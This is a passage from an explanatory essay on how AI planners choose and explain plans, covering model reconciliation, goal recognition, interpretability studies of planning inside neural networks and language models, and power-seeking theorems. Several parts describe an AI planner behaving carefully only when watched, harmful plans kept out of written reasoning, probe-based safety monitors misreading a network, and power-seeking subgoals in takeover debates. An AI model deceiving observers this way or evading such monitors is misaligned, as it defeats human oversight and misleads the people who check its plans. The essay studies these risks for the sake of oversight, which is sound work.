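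If the colleague asks why the robot takes the key, the program forbids take-key and finds no plan. This is a strong reason for taking the key if the planner can prove that no plan exists. In tests with 840 randomly generated questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86, and Krarup and colleagues couldn't determine whether those problems had a solution.

The added constraint sometimes led to a better plan than the original, especially on harder problems. This can happen because a satisficing planner doesn't examine every alternative, and a constraint may steer it away from a poor part of the search. In such cases, there is no good reason for the original plan to include A rather than B.

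Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to use the program to understand a plan for a warehouse. Half saw the plans' costs and had the differences between plans highlighted, while the other half saw the plans without these aids. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with the aids and 3 without them. Since both groups could ask contrastive questions, the result supports the display more than the use of such questions. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind each choice.

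In a later study, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) collected 160 explanations of such differences from 20 people. Of these, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. For example, saying that a truck takes a longer route describes a difference, while saying that the truck is too heavy for the bridge gives a cause.

A person can test a suspected cause by removing it from the model and planning again. With the door locked, the robot can't deliver the parcel if the program forbids take-key. If neither route required the key, the robot could deliver the parcel in two steps whether or not take-key was allowed. The locked door therefore explains why forbidding take-key prevents delivery.

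People often name the wrong cause. Of the 265 factors participants mentioned, 48 didn't affect the difference. In a satellite problem, for instance, people blamed the time needed to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. According to the study, the plans alone don't contain the information needed for causal explanations, so a person also needs access to the model.

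### Correcting the listener's model

A plan may also surprise people because their beliefs about the situation differ from the planner's model. Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it. Let π be the planner's optimal plan, M the listener's model and C(π, M) the cost of the plan in that model. A complete explanation is a set of corrections ε such that

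C(π, M + ε) = min C(π′, M + ε), taken over all plans π′

After the corrections, the listener's model has no better plan than π. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes finding ε as a search over the information that a program could give the user.

Suppose the colleague wrongly believes that the gallery is closed. They expect plan B, and plan A looks impossible to them. Telling them that the gallery is open is enough to explain plan A.

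Now suppose the colleague knows that the gallery is open but not that the robot will break the vase there. The goal is still {delivered}, and plan A is already optimal in the colleague's model. The smallest complete explanation is therefore empty, so the colleague learns nothing about the vase, even though its breaking is the only difference between the robot's model and the colleague's. Klassen et al. point out that model reconciliation could consider side effects when selecting explanations but doesn't inherently do so.

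*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) compares the smallest complete explanation with two longer ones, one that gives every difference between the models and one that gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan. The colleague would learn from either of the longer explanations that crossing the gallery breaks the vase.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these explanations in a simulated search-and-rescue task where the robot and the person had different maps of a damaged building. In the first study, 22 people explained plans by correcting a teammate's map. Those free to say as much as they liked usually listed all the differences between the maps, while those asked to be brief mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available or merely workable,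 and those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly. Both studies covered only differences between maps, and neither tested whether people noticed harmful effects.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by following the plan that the person expects, but that plan can be far from the robot's best. In the second study, the robot's own optimal plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Plans that were optimal on the person's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

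These methods originally assumed that the planner has an exact copy of the listener's model. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), later work can produce one explanation that suits several possible models. There may also be more than one smallest explanation, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some theoretically equivalent corrections more than others.

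### Explaining Monte Carlo tree search

In the earlier MCTS example, the gallery had an average reward of 0.518 and the corridor 0.466. A program could explain a preference for the gallery by citing its higher average. That explanation would be true, but it only restates how MCTS compares actions. It leaves out that the gallery's average is higher because the gallery is quicker and the reward ignores the vase.

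Because the simulations act at random, part of the gap between two routes' averages may come from mistakes that the robot would never make. Visit counts don't provide an independent reason to prefer a route, because the search visits an action more often when its average is high.

An, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, translate users' questions into logical statements that a program can check against the search tree. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, argue that experts must redesign parts of such systems whenever the problem changes. They instead have a language model identify the state and action a question is about. If the tree contains too little information about them, the planner runs more simulations from that point. The language model then writes an answer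 from the recorded statistics.

Lu and colleagues tried this on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice. The language model identified the right action for 15 questions, and 15 of the 21 answers passed all the checks. The checks were lenient because they tested only whether an answer mentioned the relevant actions and risks.

Their sample answer shows how little such an explanation can add. It says the agent moved left because left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. It gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, and it doesn't discuss every available action. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the incomplete coverage and call the evidence preliminary.

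*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) takes another approach, using additions to the basic algorithm to explain its choices. For instance, some versions of MCTS can prove that a position is won or lost. Proof that a move loses by force is a much better reason for rejecting it than a low average score.

### Predicting the next plan

If a planner is optimal, a person who knows the model, the goal and the costs can in principle work out its next plan without knowing its architecture, unless several plans tie for best. With a satisficing planner, small changes can affect the plan in ways a person can't predict from the model, goal and costs alone. In the earlier FF example, adding at-corridor to the goal made the planner send the robot through the corridor before the delivery, although going through the gallery first would have been shorter. Predicting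 this required knowing the heuristic and FF's rule for committing to actions.

HTN methods can make plans much easier to predict. Anyone who reads the two methods for the parcel problem can tell that every delivery will follow plan C if the robot starts in the storeroom and the key is on the desk. They can also predict that the planner will fail if the corridor is blocked. A large library of methods is harder to read, especially if several methods apply to the same task.

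MCTS is the hardest to predict. Two short searches of the same problem can favour different actions because they sample different futures. If a neural network supplies the values, a person must also know how it will rate situations that may not have appeared in its training data.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Sometimes an observer can see what an agent does but not its goal. Goal recognition works backwards from the actions, usually with Bayes' rule:

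P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × P(o | g)

P(g) is the probability of goal g before the observer sees anything. P(o | g) is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as observed, which depends on how the agent plans.

Suppose the robot's goal is either {delivered} or {delivered, vase-intact}, with equal probability, and the robot takes the corridor. All actions cost 1:

| Planner the observer assumes | Chance of taking the corridor for {delivered} | Chance of taking the corridor for {delivered, vase-intact} | Probability that the goal includes the vase |
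|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| HTN with only a corridor method | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The robot may have taken the corridor only because its methods contain no other route. An observer who wrongly assumes that the robot plans optimally becomes certain that its goal protects the vase. If someone later adds a method that goes through the gallery, the robot may break the vase.

Convergent subgoals are particularly weak evidence of a planner's goal. The robot needs the key for almost every goal, so a person can easily predict that it will take the key but learns little about its goal from seeing it do so.

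*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for inferring the goals of agents that plan imperfectly. The program assumes that the agent searches a limited number of states with a noisy version of A*, follows the resulting partial plan and then searches again. It can therefore recognise a goal even when the agent turns back or gets permanently stuck. It needs a model of the environment and a finite list of possible goals.

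After seeing three quarters of the agent's actions, the program ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of cases across four test domains. In one domain, where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, accuracy was 87% when the program assumed the right heuristic. It fell to 43% when the agent used a cruder heuristic than the program assumed, one that counted the unmet parts of the goal. Tan and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the agent behaving more randomly. A wrong assumption doesn't always lower accuracy. In a maze with locked doors, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agent had a better heuristic than the program assumed.

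Other methods assume that the agent follows a known set of recipes, as an HTN planner does. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) gives the example of a space station operator who opens a panel and starts a generator. These could be the first steps of a plan to increase the power supply or to produce more oxygen. If time passes and the operator does not start the oxygen generator, the power supply plan becomes more likely. An observer can draw this conclusion only if they know which steps each recipe contains.

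Goldman, Geib and Miller study "keyhole" recognition, where the agent acts without regard to the observer. They contrast this with "intended" recognition, where the agent acts so that others will understand it. Neither covers an agent that tries to mislead the observer. For example, a planner rewarded for appearing careful might send the robot through the corridor only when someone is watching.

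## Which planning algorithms neural networks learn

Most current AI systems are trained neural networks. Some combine a network with a hand-written search, such as game programs that use MCTS with a learned value function. Many others, including most language models, have no separate planner. The differences between regression, forward search, HTN planning and MCTS apply to these networks only if they learned similar algorithms during training.

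Strong play doesn't show how a network chooses its moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes a network that reached grandmaster level without an explicit search procedure. It might look ahead internally, or it might recognise good moves from patterns. Researchers investigate this with probes and causal interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. In a causal intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes as expected. Interventions are the stronger test because probes can pick up information that the network never uses.

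Both methods have found some lookahead in chess. The review reports that in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, activity associated with future moves affects the current move, and a probe can recover the best move two turns ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) traced a possible blind spot in the same program. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network favoured a more cautious move because it gave too much weight to defence around one pawn.

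### A transformer that works backward from the goal

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text in a series of layers. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next word or part of a word. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network received a list of the tree's connections, a starting node (the root) and a goal node, and had to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It couldn't write out intermediate steps, so it had to find each next node in a single forward pass.

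Suppose the connections include 3→7, 7→2, 7→9 and 2→5, the root is 3 and the goal is 5. The network finds the first step roughly like this:

| Layer | What happens | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network stores each connection as a unit and copies the goal to the position where it will write its answer | 5 |
| 2 | It looks up the connection that ends at 5 | 2 |
| 3 | It looks up the connection that ends at 2 | 7 |
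| 4 | It looks up the connection that ends at 7 | 3, the root |

The network then outputs 7, the node after the root on this path. Working backward avoids guesswork because every node except the root has exactly one node above it, whereas working forward from node 7 would require choosing between two nodes.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining, and for this task it matches regression. If moving from 2 to 5 is an action with the precondition at-2, regressing {at-5} over it gives {at-2}. But regression also rejects actions that delete another subgoal. The path-finding network has only one subgoal at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would learn to reject such actions.

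To test the explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's result for one tree with its result for another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The swap should make no difference if the layer only passes on that node. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

With six layers, the network can work backward five steps, because the first layer only prepares the connections. For longer paths, it also works backward from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting partial paths at otherwise unused positions in the text, then joins those that overlap. Swapping in partial paths from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and little effect at five, but a significant effect beyond that.

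The network also has a cruder fallback for long paths. It looks one step ahead and favours nodes with further connections over dead ends. This often works because long paths in these trees have fewer branches, but it ignores where the goal is. Someone who tested the network only on short paths would find a sound backward search and could wrongly assume it used the same method on longer ones.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised one-layer transformer can learn to solve these trees if it is allowed to write out its steps. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and it is enough to teach the transformer to write the path from the goal back to the root. To give the path from root to goal, the transformer first writes the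 backward path and then reverses it. One part of the layer finds the next node, and another detects when the path has reached the root so that the transformer can start reversing it. The proof covers trees that the network didn't see in training.

The proof doesn't explain how the six-layer network learned to do this internally, but it shows that written steps can replace extra layers. This matters for oversight because people can read a written backward path, while recovering the six-layer network's path took probes and interventions.

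### Search in both directions in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planner and no explicit model of how moves change the board.

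Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the agent's internal activity did far better than probes that read only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

These routes formed over several rounds of computation. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some examples, a short but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent used the extra time to search. Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, which combines forward and backward search.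 Their evidence that the routes grow in both directions comes from looking at examples, so it is weaker than their evidence that the routes affect behaviour.

For that, they built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers then edited its internal activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern pointing along the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers:

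| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edit, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the storeroom, a similar edit would mark the gallery as "never" and send the robot through the corridor. This would be less reliable than a dont-disturb constraint, which a sound planner always satisfies within its model. Even in the best layer, about one in five edits to a box's route failed. Someone would also have to know which squares to mark.

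### What planning means inside a language model

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but an earlier piece sometimes has to fit a later one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the word that follows.

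They call planning "latent" if it happens in a model's internal activity and not in its written output. Latent planning has two parts in their definition:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word, and this representation causes the model to produce that word.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

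Forward and backward planning in this sense don't correspond to forward search and regression, because forward planning doesn't require simulating actions, and backward planning doesn't require working out preconditions or comparing alternatives. A representation of "accountant" that makes "an" more likely would count as backward planning even if the model did no search.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. All of them usually produced "a" where it was correct, but only the largest reliably produced "an". The two smallest always chose "a". They then looked for internal features that represented the word after the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Making the features five times stronger in cases the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in some mid-sized models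 that usually failed. Those mid-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism but don't activate it strongly or often enough.

The models showed much less planning over longer distances. A writer of a rhyming couplet may choose the last word of the second line early and build the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the rest of the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did, so they found little backward planning.

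Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had each model write the second line of a rhyming couplet, then removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to fill in the gap. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained some preparation for it. In separate tests with questions, pushing a model's internal activity towards a different answer also changed its choice between "a" and "an".

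The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a weak hint in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new line helped while they were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the line. Their method also missed many rhyme features. Both studies found more planning in larger models, and neither found that small models plan whole lines well.

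### Plans that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A model can contain information about a later word without using it as a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied the line break in a couplet, where a stored plan for the second line would be useful. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

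In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, not from the information at the line break. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of couplets and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is large.

Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models.

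Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap in small language models trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from impossible ones, yet the models played ordinary moves on both. They also took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied internal activity from one board to the other. The model played the other board's best move in 66 cases after copying at layer 25 of 28, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change its behaviour.

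A safety monitor based on probes could make the same mistake if it assumes that the network acts on whatever a probe detects. A robot's network may represent the vase as fragile and still choose the gallery. Similarly, if a probe finds a plan to use the corridor, another part of the network may determine the route.

### How many steps fit in one forward pass

A language model that could plan many steps ahead internally could work out a harmful plan without writing it down. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead models can plan in this way. It tested them on star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives the connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections to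 do better than chance.

Each model trained on problems of only one depth, with no credit for partial progress. The table shows the greatest depth at which each one did detectably better than chance:

| Model | Help it received | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
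| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better than smaller models did, but long branches only slightly better. When the small transformer succeeded, its attention, which determines what information each layer draws on, was concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre. This suggests that it had learned to work backward, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did.

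The limit seems to be more on what models can discover in training than on what they can execute. After training on shallower problems, the best models handled graphs up to eight steps deep, although they had learned nothing when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead when trained on both easy and hard problems. The tree-finding network probably had the same advantage, since its random trees contained both short and long paths.

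When Xu and colleagues let models write out the backward path, the models learned to solve 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. They take this as support for monitoring written reasoning, because a model that can't do a long calculation internally has to write it down. The argument is reasonable for plans that need many dependent steps, but monitoring offers less protection against short plans such as plan A, which has only three steps. A developer could also remove the limit on internal calculation, deliberately or not, by training on a suitable mix of problems. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may have a higher limit.

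### Written lookahead that doesn't determine the move

A model's choice may depend on only part of the reasoning it writes out. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. They turned 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models whose full reasoning was available into search trees showing which moves and replies each model had considered.

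The models didn't look as far ahead as people do. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with 4 to 6 for people in earlier research. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking deeper didn't predict winning after controlling for the number of candidates.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the chosen move from each tree in two ways. One used minimax on the whole tree, so a strong reply by the opponent counted against a move. The other scored only the board immediately after each candidate move. This shallow method predicted the moves better for every model they analysed. When only one method was right, it was the shallow method 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

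These predictions depend on the formula that the researchers used to score boards, so they don't prove that the models ignored their deeper analysis. But a causal test supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues removed selected paragraphs from the written reasoning, they found that the choice of move depended mostly on the shallow parts. The reasoning was still useful overall. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, won more often when set to reason for longer.

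This is consistent with the finding that long plans need written steps. On the star graphs, a model can't find the answer without following the whole branch, so the written path has to affect the result. In four-in-a-row, a quick judgement of the next position is often good enough, so the deeper analysis can go unused. The parcel problem is more like four-in-a-row, because the robot can deliver the parcel without considering what happens to the vase. A model might write that the gallery route would break the vase and then choose that route anyway, so a person who reads such a warning should still check the plan.

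### Better planners and danger

In the household robot tasks described earlier, from the DESPITE dataset, models that planned better were not much better at avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues didn't tell the models which actions were dangerous, so the results don't show how well models avoid dangers they are told about.

The supplement to *DESPITE* gives an example, based on a real injury report, in which a robot has to throw away a knife. Grasping it by the blade takes four steps, while finding the handle first takes five. The input states that the knife is sharp and the kitchen cluttered, but the model has to infer that grasping the blade is dangerous. With all actions weighted equally, an optimal classical planner given this problem would always choose the shorter plan and grasp the blade. A language model can choose the safer plan because it has learned about knives from other text.

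Among the 18 open models, those with ten times as many parameters produced valid plans about 27 percentage points more often, but avoided danger only 4.5 points more often. For all 23 models, a simple product predicted the share of tasks completed safely very closely:

share completed safely ≈ share with a valid plan × share that avoids danger

Suppose a model produces valid plans for half of its tasks and avoids danger half of the time. It completes about 25% of the tasks safely, and another 25% of its plans work but are dangerous. If its planning becomes perfect and it still avoids danger half of the time, both figures rise to 50%. Counting only safe successes makes the model look safer, even though it now produces twice as many dangerous plans that a robot could carry out.

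The strongest planners can also differ in how safe their plans are. GPT-5 and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both found valid plans for more than 99% of the tasks, but 81% of GPT-5's valid plans were safe, compared with 57% of DeepSeek's. Reasoning at length before answering greatly improved one DeepSeek model but made two Qwen3 models worse at both planning and safety. Zhang and colleagues couldn't identify what made the three safest models different, because the models' developers don't publish training details.

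Models had particular trouble with social dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. These tasks had shorter plans on average than tasks with physical dangers, so the difficulty didn't come from planning. Like the colleague's missing key, these dangers are easy to avoid once someone has recognised them as a problem.

### Which safety contrasts carry over

A neural network that learns regression doesn't necessarily have readable subgoals. The tree-finding transformer works backward, but its subgoals are patterns of numbers that researchers need a probe to decode. Explanations of symbolic plans rely on named preconditions and effects, which these networks lack. Probes also reveal only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues looked for movements and pushes, so their probes would not have detected a vase.

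There is some evidence that learned planners can drop a subgoal when circumstances change, as regression drops have-key once the door is unlocked. The tree-finding network uses the connections in its input, so it isn't limited to the routes in its training data. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban agent changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared. But neither study tested what happens when a condition that was useful for almost every goal in training, such as holding a key, stops being useful. A network might keep pursuing that condition out of something like habit, as MCTS might with an outdated value function.

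Hanna and Ameisen found that their models used different mechanisms for different planning tasks, so their results aren't evidence of a general-purpose search that could apply the same subgoals everywhere. None of these studies found a learned equivalent of an HTN planner's fixed set of methods. An edit that steers a network away from a route in one situation doesn't guarantee that it will avoid that route in others.

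The effect of longer search on errors is also unclear. Extra time improved the Sokoban agent's plans, but Bush and colleagues didn't test whether it could also lead the agent to exploit mistakes in its own internal predictions, as explicit planners do with learned models and scores.

The contrast in side effects between backward and forward search remains untested. A tree contains nothing that a path could damage. Sokoban has irreversible moves, but they can prevent the agent from winning, whereas the robot can break the vase and still succeed. Researchers could add a breakable object that doesn't affect the reward, then train some networks that search mainly backward and others that search mainly forward. If the contrast holds in these networks, probes should find the object's condition less often in the backward-searching ones. Researchers could also add a small penalty for breaking the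 object and compare how quickly each kind of network learns not to break it.

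## Does the algorithm matter, or only the goal and the plan?

A hand-written A* program and a trained network might both send the robot through the gallery, and the vase breaks either way. Cases like this suggest an argument that planner architecture has no bearing on safety:

1. Sound and complete planners with the same model and the same goal have the same set of solutions available.
2. Harm comes from carrying out a plan, not from searching for one.
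3. So the search method doesn't affect safety. Only the goal and the plan do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, defended a related view in published discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that disagrees with Yudkowsky, interprets his view as the claim that any effective thinking amounts to a search for inputs whose results score well on some measure. If that is right, regression and MCTS are two forms of the same dangerous search.

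*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with Wentworth about those discussions, illustrates this with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth expects most plans that might work to involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values, because those values take a lot of information to specify. The list contains these dangerous plans even though nobody has chosen or carried out any of them. Wentworth thinks people are wrong to blame the AI system that makes the decisions and overlook the difficulty of the search itself.

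On this view, an AI system that only answers questions isn't safe either. Wentworth argues that the space of plans is so large that a person would have to read a great many before finding a good one, and might not recognise the bad ones. By this argument, someone who asks the system for 100 plans shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable.

### The same solutions, different plans

A complete planner always finds a plan if one exists, but there may be some plans it can never return. A*, for example, never returns plan B when all costs are 1.

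The parcel problem is small enough to count the solutions. With the goal {delivered}, 35 plans have at most six actions. Of these, 27 break the vase, and only plan C leaves both the vase and the key as the colleague would wish. Here is how often different ways of choosing a plan break the vase:

| How the planner chooses | Breaks the vase |
|---|---|
| Returns the shortest plan | Always |
| Picks one of the 35 plans at random | 77% of the time |
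| Depth-first forward search, options in random order | 50% of the time |
| Depth-first regression, options in random order | 50% of the time |
| HTN planning with the two methods from earlier | Never |

(Both depth-first searches skip any state or set of subgoals they have already visited. The HTN planner receives the task deliver-parcel, since it doesn't plan from a goal.)

Search direction makes no difference here. In both depth-first searches, what happens to the vase depends on whether the gallery or the corridor comes first in the random order. But the table as a whole shows that the search method can matter, because the outcomes differ between rows even though the actions and the initial state are the same in every row.

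Some planners also can't find every solution. The two HTN methods allow only one of the 35 plans. If an MCTS planner stops each simulation after three actions, its first search can find only one delivery, plan A.

The count gives some support to Wentworth's list, since most short plans for the delivery break the vase. But the share of bad plans on a list is a poor guide to which plan a particular search will return. The shortest-plan rule does worse than a random choice, and the HTN planner does much better.

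With enough computation, planners that look for the best plan according to their model converge on it. If there is only one such plan, the planner's architecture no longer affects which plan it chooses, so a defender of the argument could reply that these differences are limited to weak planners. But when a learned model has errors, a longer search can produce worse plans, as the two-room experiment showed, and the details of the search matter again.

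### When there is no finished plan to inspect

A plan causes harm only when it is carried out. For classical problems, a person can test the finished plan for side effects before then, without knowing which planner produced it.

On larger problems, a planner may never have a complete plan. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives the example of a scientist whose experiments each depend on the results of the last. A complete plan would need a response to every possible result, including ways of rethinking the theory after surprises that never happen. Even chess is too large for a program to list all its moves and replies at the start of a game.

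The commenter concludes that an AI system asked for such a plan can only report that it found none, run out of time or memory, return a plan that tells people to run some other reasoning program, or choose one action at a time and ask for new observations after each.

Only the last two are useful, and neither gives people a full plan to approve, so they have to judge the program that will make the later choices. People already have to do this for a robot controlled by MCTS, because it searches again after every action.

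### Retargetability

A theorem better supports the view that architecture doesn't matter. The result by Turner and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that in some environments, most reward functions lead optimal agents to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

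They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
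| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six orders favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all rearrangements of a parameter its orbit, so these six rows are one orbit.

Now let A be one set of outcomes, such as {ghost}, and B another, such as {cherry, apple}. A parameter favours B if the agent is more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A. A decision procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every parameter that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two parameters share any of these. The theorem says that in every orbit

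(number of parameters favouring B) ≥ n × (number of parameters favouring A)

The proof is a counting argument, since each parameter that favours A comes with n others that favour B. In Pac-Man, n is 2 because one can swap the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's.

The same tendency appears under quite different decision rules:

| Decision rule | Orders favouring survival | Ties | Orders favouring death |
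|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most valuable outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the least valuable outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, with much higher odds for valuable outcomes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually avoids the ghost. Averaged over the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, each of these rules leads to survival two thirds of the time, exactly as often as picking an outcome at random. This happens because the agent survives in two of the three outcomes, so it doesn't require any instinct for survival.

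The theorem also applies to the storeroom. Suppose a planner gives a value to each of the 20 reachable states, 18 of which require the key, and chooses which one to end in. Whatever the initial values, at least nine times as many rearrangements of them favour a state that requires the key as favour one that doesn't.

### Which planners the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for seven decision rules. The rules not in the table include drawing k outcomes at random and keeping the best, and choosing at random from the top fraction of outcomes. A more general theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

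These results cover exhaustive tree search to a fixed depth, since it is one way to find the most valuable outcome. MCTS isn't one of the seven rules. With few simulations, its choice also depends on the shape of the tree, because it can easily miss a valuable outcome at the end of a narrow path.

MCTS probably shows the same tendency when it runs many simulations. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but don't prove, that a procedure that converges on a retargetable one will behave similarly after a finite time. UCT would be such a procedure, because it converges on the optimal choice under suitable conditions. Turner and Tadepalli also expect powerful planning algorithms that can reliably find high-scoring outcomes to be retargetable.

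Weak algorithms may not be retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could make it leave. An algorithm that could also explore the next three rooms would be retargetable. It would stay in the first room if the key there were worth more than the sword further on, and would leave to get the sword if their values were swapped.

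In a second example from the game, the player has five actions. Suppose that four lead to death and the fifth, climbing down the ladder, is safe. If a procedure scores only the immediate actions, most arrangements of the scores favour a fatal one. If it scores the final outcomes, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. The theorem therefore predicts opposite tendencies for architectures that look ahead and those that don't.

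HTN planning may be another exception, although Turner and Tadepalli don't prove this. Their example of a procedure that isn't retargetable always makes the same choice. An HTN planner with deliver-parcel as its only task works this way, because the robot will follow plan C however you rearrange the values of the 20 final states.

The planner can still pursue convergent subgoals. Plan C takes the key every time because the person who wrote the method included that step. The choice also stays fixed only while the library of methods is small. If someone wrote a task and a method for each of the 20 final states, people could redirect the planner by giving it a different task, and 18 of the 20 tasks would involve taking the key.

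### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

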